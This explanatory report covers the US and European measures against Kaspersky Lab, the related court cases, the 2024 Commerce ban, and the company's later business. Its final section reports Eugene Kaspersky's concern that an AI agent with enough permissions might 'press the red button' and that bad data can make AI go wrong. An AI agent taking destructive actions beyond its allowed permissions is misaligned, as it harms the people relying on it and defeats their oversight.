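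DHS also did not need proof of past spying, because the law it used lets it act on a threat that is "known or reasonably suspected". Acting Secretary Elaine Duke wrote that the risks existed whether or not anyone had already misused the software. *No proof Kaspersky tools used to breach US fed systems* (Bushell-Embling, 2017) reports that Manfra acknowledged DHS had no conclusive evidence of a breach of federal systems through Kaspersky products. A government can reasonably drop a supplier on these grounds, because it has other suppliers and a breach could be very damaging. From Kaspersky's side, the argument is weak because no amount of good conduct could refute it.

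### Directive 17-01

Pressure had been building in Congress since March 2017, after Russia's interference in the 2016 presidential election. In May a senator asked six intelligence chiefs whether they would be comfortable with Kaspersky software on their own computers, and all six said no. In July the government's purchasing agency removed the company from a list of approved vendors. Kaspersky wrote to DHS on 18 July offering information and help. DHS replied in August that it would be in touch again shortly, and he next heard from it on 13 September, when Duke issued Directive 17-01.

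DHS's *BOD 17-01* gave agencies 30 days to find Kaspersky products on their systems, 60 days to plan their removal and 90 days to begin it. It did not cover national security systems, Kaspersky code inside other companies' products, or the company's training and threat intelligence services. Fourteen agencies found the software. The company could object in writing, and did so at length in November, but some agencies had already removed its products by then. Duke upheld the directive without changes on 6 December.

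The federal licences were worth less than $54,000, about 0.03% of the company's annual American sales. The damage to its reputation was much greater. Best Buy had stopped selling its products a few days before the Directive, other retailers followed, and customers returned software, citing the government's actions. The United States had accounted for a quarter of the company's worldwide sales in 2016. Christopher Krebs, a senior DHS official, said in October that the Directive was "a fairly strong signal to consumers".

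### The NSA employee's home computer

That same month, press reports appeared to supply the missing proof. The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed people, wrote that hackers working for the Russian government had used a National Security Agency (NSA) contractor's Kaspersky antivirus to steal secret files from his home computer in 2015. The files described how the NSA breaks into foreign networks. The New York Times added that Israeli spies had discovered the operation after breaking into Kaspersky's network and watching in real time as someone searched customers' machines for keywords.

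This is technically plausible. A scanner can search for a code name or a secrecy marking as easily as for a virus signature.

The company gave a different account in Kaspersky Lab's *Preliminary results of the internal investigation into alleged incident* and then in a fuller report. It said it knew of only one such incident, in 2014:

1. On 11 September 2014 a home version of its software detected malware on a computer in the United States. The malware appeared to belong to Equation Group, which the company had been investigating since March, according to Kaspersky Lab.
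2. The user later switched the antivirus off to run a key generator for a pirated copy of Microsoft Office. The generator contained a backdoor, which could have let other people into the computer.
3. The user turned the antivirus back on, and on 4 October it removed the key generator, according to Security Affairs' *Kaspersky provided further details on NSA Incident*. It also detected an archive of new Equation Group files. The user had joined KSN, so the software automatically sent the archive to the company.
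4. An analyst found that it contained source code, the human-readable text of the programs, as well as what seemed to be classified documents. The analyst told Kaspersky, who ordered the company to delete the archive.

Kaspersky Lab said it did not need anything other than finished programs to improve its protection, "let alone presumably classified Word documents". It offered its data for an independent audit and said it had found no intrusion into its network apart from Duqu 2.0, an attack it had disclosed in June 2015. Duqu 2.0 may well have been the Israeli operation.

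The user was almost certainly Nghia Hoang Pho, an NSA employee, not a contractor. He developed hacking tools and kept secret material at home between 2010 and March 2015. He pleaded guilty in December 2017, as Krebs on Security (2017) reported, and was sentenced to 66 months the following September. He was convicted of keeping the material, which does not establish how Russia obtained it. RFE/RL's *U.S. Case Involved Alleged Russian Intelligence Theft Through Kaspersky* (2018) still described the software's role as an allegation.

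In both versions, Kaspersky software found American hacking tools on a private computer. They differ on whether Russian intelligence was behind the search or got the files afterwards. It was sensible for Kaspersky to delete the archive, since possessing another country's secrets is dangerous, but outsiders now can't examine what the company received or confirm that nobody copied it first. The American government has not published its evidence either. Even by Kaspersky's own account, an automatic upload brought secret NSA files within reach of a Moscow company without anyone there planning it, which is close to what DHS feared.

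### Section 1634 and the courts

Congress turned the Directive into a wider, permanent ban. Senator Jeanne Shaheen had first proposed barring only the Defense Department from using Kaspersky software. But section 1634 of the annual defence act, which President Trump signed on 12 December 2017, barred the whole federal government from using any hardware, software or services that the company had developed "in whole or in part". The ban covered Kaspersky code in other firms' products and made no exception for national security systems. It took effect on 1 October 2018.

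The company sued twice. In the first suit, filed in December 2017, it argued that DHS had punished it without a fair hearing or enough evidence. In the second, filed in February 2018, Kaspersky Lab (2018) argued that section 1634 was a bill of attainder, a law that punishes a named person or group without a trial. The US Constitution forbids such bills, which the English Parliament used to sentence people to death, and American courts have extended the prohibition to lesser punishments such as banishment, confiscation and exclusion from a profession.

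The district court dismissed both suits in May 2018, and the appeals court upheld the dismissals on 30 November. A law is a bill of attainder only if it both singles somebody out and punishes them. The government admitted that section 1634 singled out Kaspersky Lab, so the remaining question was whether the section punished the company. Judge David Tatel, who wrote the appeals court's opinion in *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2018), applied three tests to answer that question.

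Under the functional test, usually the most important, a court compares a law's burden with its stated purpose. If the burden is far out of proportion, the court may infer that the purpose is a cover for punishment. Here the purpose was to protect federal computers, and Congress banned the software only from those, leaving everyone else free to buy it. The company suggested milder options, such as an expiry date, a condition that it leave Russia, or debarment, the normal procedure for excluding a contractor. Tatel replied that debarment would have stopped new contracts but left installed software in place, and that the other options either protected the government less or hardly helped the company.

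Kaspersky Lab also argued that Congress should have written a general rule for all security firms with servers or business in Russia. The court thought Congress could reasonably treat the company as a class of its own because it was the one the experts had warned about.

Under the historical test, a court asks whether the law resembles the punishments of the past. The company compared itself to former Confederates and Communists whom earlier laws had barred from certain jobs. Tatel found the comparison strained. He reasoned that a company can lose money when its reputation is damaged, but it doesn't suffer as a disgraced person does. Kaspersky Lab could also still sell antivirus software to the rest of the world.

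Under the motivational test, a court looks for a clear intention to punish in the law's legislative record. The company could cite only a few public statements by Shaheen, and those were about protecting federal systems. Tatel concluded that section 1634 was "prophylactic, not punitive", meaning that it was intended to prevent harm, and that it amounted to the government, as a customer, taking its business elsewhere.

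The suit over the Directive failed because the company lacked standing, the right to bring a case. Section 1634 prohibited everything the Directive did, so striking down the Directive would not have helped the company. As a result, neither court ruled on whether DHS's evidence was good enough or its procedure fair. The appeals court also treated the congressional hearings as a record of what Congress had heard, without deciding whether it was true. Kaspersky lost both cases, but no judge found that he or his company had done anything wrong.

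### The Global Transparency Initiative

On 23 October 2017, between the Directive and the defence act, the company announced a plan to let outsiders check its work. It later opened "transparency centres" in Zurich, Madrid, Kuala Lumpur and São Paulo, where governments and large customers could inspect its source code. To guard against the company showing inspectors clean code and distributing different software, visitors could also compile the code, turning it into a working program, and compare the result with the version the company distributes.

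In May 2018 Kaspersky Lab said it would move some of its core infrastructure to Switzerland, including the storage of data from many foreign customers and the assembly and digital signing of software for foreign markets. It completed the data move in November 2020. Data from Russia and some other countries still went to Moscow.

The initiative could do nothing about the ties of Kaspersky and his managers. It partly addressed the concern about Russian law, because data that stays in Switzerland is harder for the FSB to intercept. But the company's leaders and many of its programmers remained in Moscow, where the FSB could still pressure them.

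Inspection helped least with the risk from antivirus software's access to files. An inspector might find a hidden backdoor, but every antivirus program openly needs to be able to copy and delete files. The danger is that somebody could misuse that ability through a later update that nobody has inspected. An American official told Reuters in 2022 that the centres were not "even a fig leaf", because engineers in Moscow still handled the updates.

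### Europe

European governments took up much the same argument, but most of their measures were narrower than section 1634, and several were only advice.

| Date | Who acted | Measure | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2017 | UK National Cyber Security Centre | Told departments to avoid Russian antivirus software where Russian access would endanger national security | Advice |
| 21 December 2017 | Lithuanian government | Barred Kaspersky software from computers that run critical systems | Binding |
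| 14 May 2018 | Dutch government | Phased the software out of central government and urged companies that run vital services to do the same | Binding on government, advice to companies |
| 13 June 2018 | European Parliament | Called for EU institutions to exclude dangerous programs, naming Kaspersky's | Non-binding resolution |
| 15 March 2022 | German Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) | Warned all users and recommended switching to other products | Official warning, no duty to comply |
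| March 2022 | Italian government | Told public bodies to replace Russian antivirus software | Binding on public bodies |

The British centre saw "no compelling case" for extending its advice to the general public, although Barclays stopped offering the software to new customers. The Dutch justice minister called his government's decision precautionary and said he knew of no misuse in the Netherlands.

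The European Parliament passed a resolution on cyber defence, by 476 votes to 151, that named Kaspersky Lab as an example of programs "confirmed as malicious". The resolution was not binding, but Kaspersky Lab suspended its joint projects with European police in protest. Nobody had confirmed that its programs were malicious, and when a Belgian member asked for the evidence, the European Commission answered in April 2019 that it was "not in possession of any evidence regarding potential issues" with the company's products.

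Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 made the old argument more urgent. Three weeks later, Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, warned that a Russian manufacturer could carry out attacks itself, be forced to take part in them, or be used in them without its knowledge. Kaspersky's company asked the administrative court in Cologne to order the agency to withdraw the warning, arguing that the decision was political and that the BSI had found no technical flaw.

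The court refused on 1 April 2022. German law allows the BSI to warn of security gaps, and the judges reasoned that, because of the access it has, any antivirus program would count as one if users could not trust its maker. The Swiss data centres did not persuade them, because programmers in Russia might still be able to reach the data. They also thought it practically impossible to monitor every update. A higher court in Münster upheld the decision on 28 April. In June the Federal Constitutional Court declined to hear the company's complaint because the company had not yet gone through a full trial in the lower courts.

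None of the governments in the table is known to have withdrawn its measure. Germans can still legally buy and use the software, although the BSI advises against it.

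## What did the 2024 US ban change, and what does Kaspersky do now?

In June 2024 the Commerce Department issued a Final Determination that barred Kaspersky Lab from selling antivirus and other cybersecurity software to anyone in the United States, and from updating the copies Americans already had. The 2017 measures had removed Kaspersky's software only from the US government's computers, and everyone else could still buy it.

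### A regulator instead of a customer

The appeals court had upheld the earlier ban partly because the government was only choosing its own suppliers. To reach private customers, the Commerce Department needed a different power, which it found in an executive order President Trump had issued in May 2019. The order declared a national emergency over threats from "foreign adversaries" to the supply of information and communications technology, according to LexBlog's summary. It lets the Department prohibit private deals that pose an "undue or unacceptable" risk, and the Department's rules list Russia as an adversary. Kaspersky Lab was the first company the Department banned this way, according to *Commerce Department Prohibits Russian Kaspersky Software for U.S. Customers* (2024), a press release from its Bureau of Industry and Security.

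The process that led to the ban took almost three years. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Final Determination* (2024) dates it from 25 August 2021, when the Justice Department asked the Commerce Department to review the company's American business. That was six months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so the war did not start the case, though it probably did not help the company. Commerce issued a subpoena on 25 May 2022 and met with Kaspersky Lab twice that year. On 5 October 2023 it served an Initial Determination proposing a ban. The company submitted its objections and proposed remedies on 3 January 2024 and answered further questions nine days later. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo signed the decision on 14 June, and the Department announced it on 20 June.

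Kaspersky Lab had three months to answer a draft of the 2024 ban, whereas in 2017 it could object to Directive 17-01 only after DHS had issued it. Commerce concluded that the company had offered new arguments but no new evidence. Its detailed replies are in an appendix that it keeps confidential to protect business information, so the public has only a summary.

### The Department's reasoning

Much of the Commerce Department's case repeats what DHS argued in 2017, but it defines Kaspersky's own role more clearly. The Department had to show that Russia could direct the company. It pointed out that a Russian firm, AO Kaspersky Lab, owns the intellectual property, that much of the software development takes place in Russia, and that the founder, majority owner and chief executive is a Russian national who lives there. His schooling and acquaintances are not part of the case. His residence and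 ownership are much easier to establish, and he could not rebut them by denying that he was a spy.

The company did not dispute that it was under Russian jurisdiction or had to comply with FSB requests. In 2017 it had stressed the legal limits on such requests.

Commerce then described how Russia could use this control, including by spying through KSN, the company's cloud service. Kaspersky Lab decides which signs of a threat make a file suspicious and can change them daily, so it could choose signs that find sensitive documents. The company replied that its staff in Russia could see only statistics and data that did not identify anyone. Commerce answered that this was an internal policy, which the company's leaders could change at will and its engineers could get around. It added that, according to the licence agreements, the software collects device identifiers, registration details and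 location, which together could identify a person.

The Department also warned of sabotage, as DHS had in 2017. It said Russia could use the software's access to the kernel, the core of the operating system, to install malware, or could have the company withhold signature updates from chosen customers.

Kaspersky Lab said that its products had safeguards against malicious code. The Department went beyond the arguments of 2017 by replying that the company could help Russian hackers without planting anything. Kaspersky Lab knows which programs its customers run, and its researchers are often among the first to learn of flaws in those programs. It could tell the hackers about a flaw and give them a list of computers that have it. This is a stronger argument than the fear of a hidden backdoor, because inspecting the source code would not reveal that somebody in Moscow had passed on a list.

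The published decision does not accuse Kaspersky of having done any of this. The Department mentions only unclassified information from other agencies, public sources and the company's own documents. It declined to weigh how well the software caught viruses, reasoning that a product can protect its individual users and still endanger the country.

### Remedies, deadlines and exemptions

Kaspersky Lab proposed changes to its American operations and staffing. The Commerce Department rejected them because employees abroad, including in Russia, would still have had technical access to the systems. The company also offered technical and operational safeguards. The department objected that these did not address the deliberate withholding of updates, misuse of the software's access to the kernel, or flaws that might enter the code during development, which happens largely outside the United States.

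The Department found that none of the data safeguards would be "completely effective", a standard that hardly any security measure meets. It is hard to see what the company could have offered, short of moving its development and management out of Russia, and even then its owner would have been a Russian living in Moscow. The chance to propose remedies was therefore of little use to a company whose nationality was the problem. Still, the Department may have been right that partial safeguards were not worth the trouble when customers could buy other antivirus programs.

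The ban took effect in two stages:

1. From 20 July 2024, Kaspersky Lab could not make new agreements with American customers for the prohibited products.
2. From 29 September 2024, it could not send them signature or program updates or run KSN on their computers. The resale of its software, and its use inside other companies' products, also became illegal.

The second deadline mattered more to existing customers, because without new signatures their scanners would protect them less every week. People can legally keep using the software without penalty. Companies and individuals who break the ban on sales and updates risk civil penalties, or criminal ones for wilful violations.

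The Department exempted threat intelligence reports, security training and consulting, as long as they were purely informational or educational. An American bank, for example, may still buy a Kaspersky report on a group of hackers. The report does not run on the bank's computers, so it gives nobody in Moscow access to them.

### Export controls and sanctions

Alongside the ban, the Commerce Department put two Russian companies, AO Kaspersky Lab and OOO Kaspersky Group, and the British holding company Kaspersky Labs Limited on the Entity List, its register of foreign organisations subject to special export controls. Anyone sending them goods or technology covered by American export rules now needs a licence, which the government will normally refuse, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Adds Russian Cybersecurity Firm to Entity List, Issues ICTS Restrictions* (2024).

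Commerce said it listed the three companies because they had worked with Russia's armed forces and intelligence services to further Moscow's "cyber intelligence objectives". This allegation of actual conduct is more serious than anything in the Final Determination, which based the ban on what Russia could make Kaspersky do. A listing legally requires "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, but Commerce did not set out those facts in its announcement.

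On 21 June the Treasury imposed sanctions on twelve of the company's executives, which cut them off from dealings with Americans. *US imposes sanctions on leadership of Russian company Kaspersky Lab* (Pavliuk and Protz, 2024) lists four board members among them, including Igor Chekunov, the chief legal officer, whose past Bloomberg had written about in 2015. The Treasury did not sanction Eugene Kaspersky or the company, according to CRN's *US Sanctions Kaspersky Executives After Domestic Cybersecurity Sales Ban*.

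The Treasury may have left Eugene Kaspersky off the list to avoid sanctioning his whole company, so his absence is not evidence of a finding in his favour. Under the Treasury's general rules, sanctions on a person also apply to any company in which that person owns half or more. Because he is the majority owner, naming him would have cut off the whole company, including its exempt services, and caused trouble for customers and banks in many other countries.

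Kaspersky Lab (2024) called the sanctions "unjustified and baseless" and blamed the geopolitical climate and "theoretical concerns". The complaint has some merit when applied to the ban, which is explicitly based on what might happen. The company also said that neither it nor its management had "any ties to any government". This went further than its earlier denial of "inappropriate" ties, and it is hard to reconcile with the company's acknowledged work for the FSB.

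### UltraAV and the end of the American business

Kaspersky Lab decided that its American business was no longer viable and began closing it on 20 July 2024, the day of the first deadline. It arranged for its American antivirus customers to move to UltraAV, a product of the American company Pango, and told them by email in early September.

Later that month, an update removed Kaspersky's program from customers' Windows computers and installed UltraAV in its place without asking them first. Many did not expect the change, and some who had never heard of UltraAV wondered whether it was malware. Kaspersky said it wanted to avoid a gap in their protection.

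This was a reasonable aim, since many people would have ignored an email and kept using a scanner that no longer received updates. But the handover also confirmed one of the Department's technical points, because the company had used a single update to put another firm's software on many American computers without their owners doing anything.

The ban very probably still stood in December 2026. *Is Kaspersky Still Safe to Use in 2026?* (2026), a guide on a website that earns commissions from antivirus sales, treated the ban as in force in May. There has been no sign of a repeal since. Global Trade Alert's *Commerce Department adds Kaspersky Lab and associated companies to the Entity List* (2024), an entry in a database of trade restrictions, shows no revocation date for the export listing.

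### The business in 2025 and 2026

By its own figures, Kaspersky Lab did not shrink overall after losing the US market. It reported record sales of $822 million for 2024, the year of the ban. For 2025, Kaspersky Lab (2026) reported a workforce of more than 5,500 and sales of $836 million, which it calculated at fixed exchange rates, giving growth of 4%. At actual rates, it reported sales of $944.6 million, 15% more than in 2024. Much of the difference between the two 2025 figures is probably due to the rouble, which rose sharply against the dollar that year.

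Kaspersky's growth now comes from sales to businesses, which rose by 16% in 2025. Sales of protection for individual computers grew by only 1%, and other products accounted for most of the increase. Consumer sales fell by 3% excluding the United States, so the full decline was presumably larger. In Russia and neighbouring countries, consumer sales rose by 16%, the region's best result in the company's history.

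The company depends on its home market far more than it used to. In June 2026, Eugene Kaspersky said at the St Petersburg International Economic Forum that exports bring in about half of its revenue, compared with 80% in the best years. The business newspaper Vedomosti (2026), whose director chaired the session, reported the remark. Half of the 2025 total would be between $420 million and $470 million, depending on the exchange rate, which is still a lot of foreign business for a Russian software company under American sanctions.

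He is still both the company's chief executive and its chief salesman. *Flying north in a window-seat* (2026), his blog post about the forum, describes panel discussions, a radio interview and only half an hour to look at the other stands. He told Ekspert in May that his priority countries included Brazil, Egypt, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Nigeria, India, Indonesia and Thailand. None of them is in Europe or North America. He said that Russia has the brains to build its own technology but not the market, and that its IT projects would not survive without exports.

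Kaspersky Lab had not planned to make hardware, but it invested in its own devices after Western suppliers left Russia, according to the Russian technology site CNews (2026). CNews wrote in its headline that Eugene Kaspersky was "launching production", but in June 2026 he was still negotiating with manufacturers in India and Saudi Arabia, who would build devices to run the company's software. Kaspersky Lab would sell them intellectual property and ship no goods across a border. "We will be left without customs," he said. The company would also avoid the costs of materials, storage and delivery, which he had described to Ekspert as a completely different kind of economics.

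### KasperskyOS and the phone that "cannot be hacked"

Kaspersky's most ambitious project is KasperskyOS, an operating system that should make much of his original business unnecessary. Kaspersky Lab's page on GITEX Asia 2025, a trade fair in Singapore, quotes him as calling ever-higher spending on protection "a dead-end strategy", although he admitted that he appreciated the money. He wants engineers to redesign systems so that most attacks achieve nothing, an idea the company markets as "Cyber Immunity".

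In most operating systems the kernel is very large. It contains the drivers for the hardware, the file system and much else, and a flaw in any of these can give an attacker the whole machine. KasperskyOS works differently:

1. The kernel is very small and does little more than run programs and pass messages between them. Drivers, the file system and the network software run outside it as separate programs.
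2. Each program has its own area of memory and can't read or change another's. It can only send messages through the kernel.
3. A security module checks every message against rules that the device's developers have written, and blocks whatever they have not expressly allowed.

KasperskyOS uses rules to limit what a program can do, even if an attacker controls it. For example, an attacker might take over a picture viewer by sending a malicious picture. If no rule allows the viewer to contact the network or open the address book, the attacker can do little beyond controlling the viewer. This protection doesn't depend on recognising the malicious picture, as an ordinary antivirus program must.

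Other systems use similar designs, and the principle is sound. The company already sells KasperskyOS in simple office terminals and in gateways that protect industrial equipment and cars. Sales of these products grew by 85% in 2025, though the company did not give a dollar figure.

A phone is much harder to secure, because it has to run many different programs and accept data from strangers all day. Kaspersky showed one at the St Petersburg forum on 4 June 2026 and said nobody could hack it. According to CNews, the company had made a few dozen and was offering them for pilot testing, but they were not on sale. He had already told Ekspert that the KasperskyOS phone he uses for work is "impossible to hack".

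He undermined this claim in the same interview. Kaspersky told Ekspert that the phone's design was Russian and its components Chinese, although CNews describes the hardware platform as Russian. He also brought up Operation Triangulation, a spying campaign against iPhones that his company uncovered in 2023 after finding the spyware on its own employees' phones. The attackers had used an undocumented feature of Apple's chips, apparently meant for testing, to access all of the phone's memory. An operating system can enforce its rules only if the chips it runs on work as their makers say. Kaspersky cannot rule out a similar feature in Chinese chips, and he agreed with his interviewer that national hardware would have to be "the next stage".

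The kernel, the security module and the rules could also contain mistakes, and a user can still be tricked into giving away a password. Only a few dozen of the phones exist, so few skilled attackers have had a chance or a reason to try breaking into one. Calling a break-in "impossible" is a sales claim, but the phone is plausibly much harder to break into than an ordinary one, partly because it does less. In May it could not yet run MAX, a Russian messaging app.

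The design would not have satisfied the Commerce Department either. It protects the phone's owner from outsiders and badly written programs, but the owner still has to trust the company that writes the operating system and its updates.

### What he says about artificial intelligence

Kaspersky has mostly discussed AI as a tool for criminals. "AI is in the hands of the bad guys," he told the Indian news agency PTI in April 2025, in an interview published by The Week as *Eugene Kaspersky sounds alarm on AI-driven cybercrime outpacing traditional defences urges rethink* (2025). He said faked voices and images had become so good that people should not trust anyone who called them. He recommended devices that are immune by design, which his company sells.

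In June 2026 Eugene Kaspersky told the news site Gazeta.ru, as quoted by RT (2026), that AI is a search engine that cannot think of anything new and therefore "categorically" cannot take control from people. As evidence, he said that he had given an AI a problem he had invented, and that it had found no answer because there was none online. One failed puzzle is poor evidence, and his view was out of date, because AI models had by then solved mathematical problems whose answers nobody had published.

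By November he was more worried. He wrote a column for Ekspert about AI agents, programs that carry out a series of actions on their own. A Chinese summary, IT之家's *卡巴斯基CEO警告：AI短期内未必毁灭人类，但正成为黑客新武器* (2026), appears to describe the same column. According to this account, he had expected AI-assisted attacks to become much more common in five years, but it took less than two. He had also believed a language model could do no great harm as long as nobody connected it to the "red button", but he now thinks an agent with enough permissions might press it.

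Kaspersky still rejects the idea that machines will become conscious and turn on humanity. The two positions are compatible if he means that people will be giving the orders. But an agent can do damage without ambitions of its own, and he told Ekspert in May that AI can malfunction or go wrong after someone feeds it bad data.

He has said less about defence. In the same May interview, he announced that his company was developing a system of several AI agents with Sber, Russia's largest bank, to monitor customers' protection around the clock. He said dozens of his employees work on AI and he wants them to be mathematicians first, though he does not use AI himself.

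Researchers at Kaspersky publish forecasts. Gibson (2026) reports in *How AI is driving cybersecurity trends in 2027* that they expect more attacks involving AI agents and more business software containing code that no human has reviewed.
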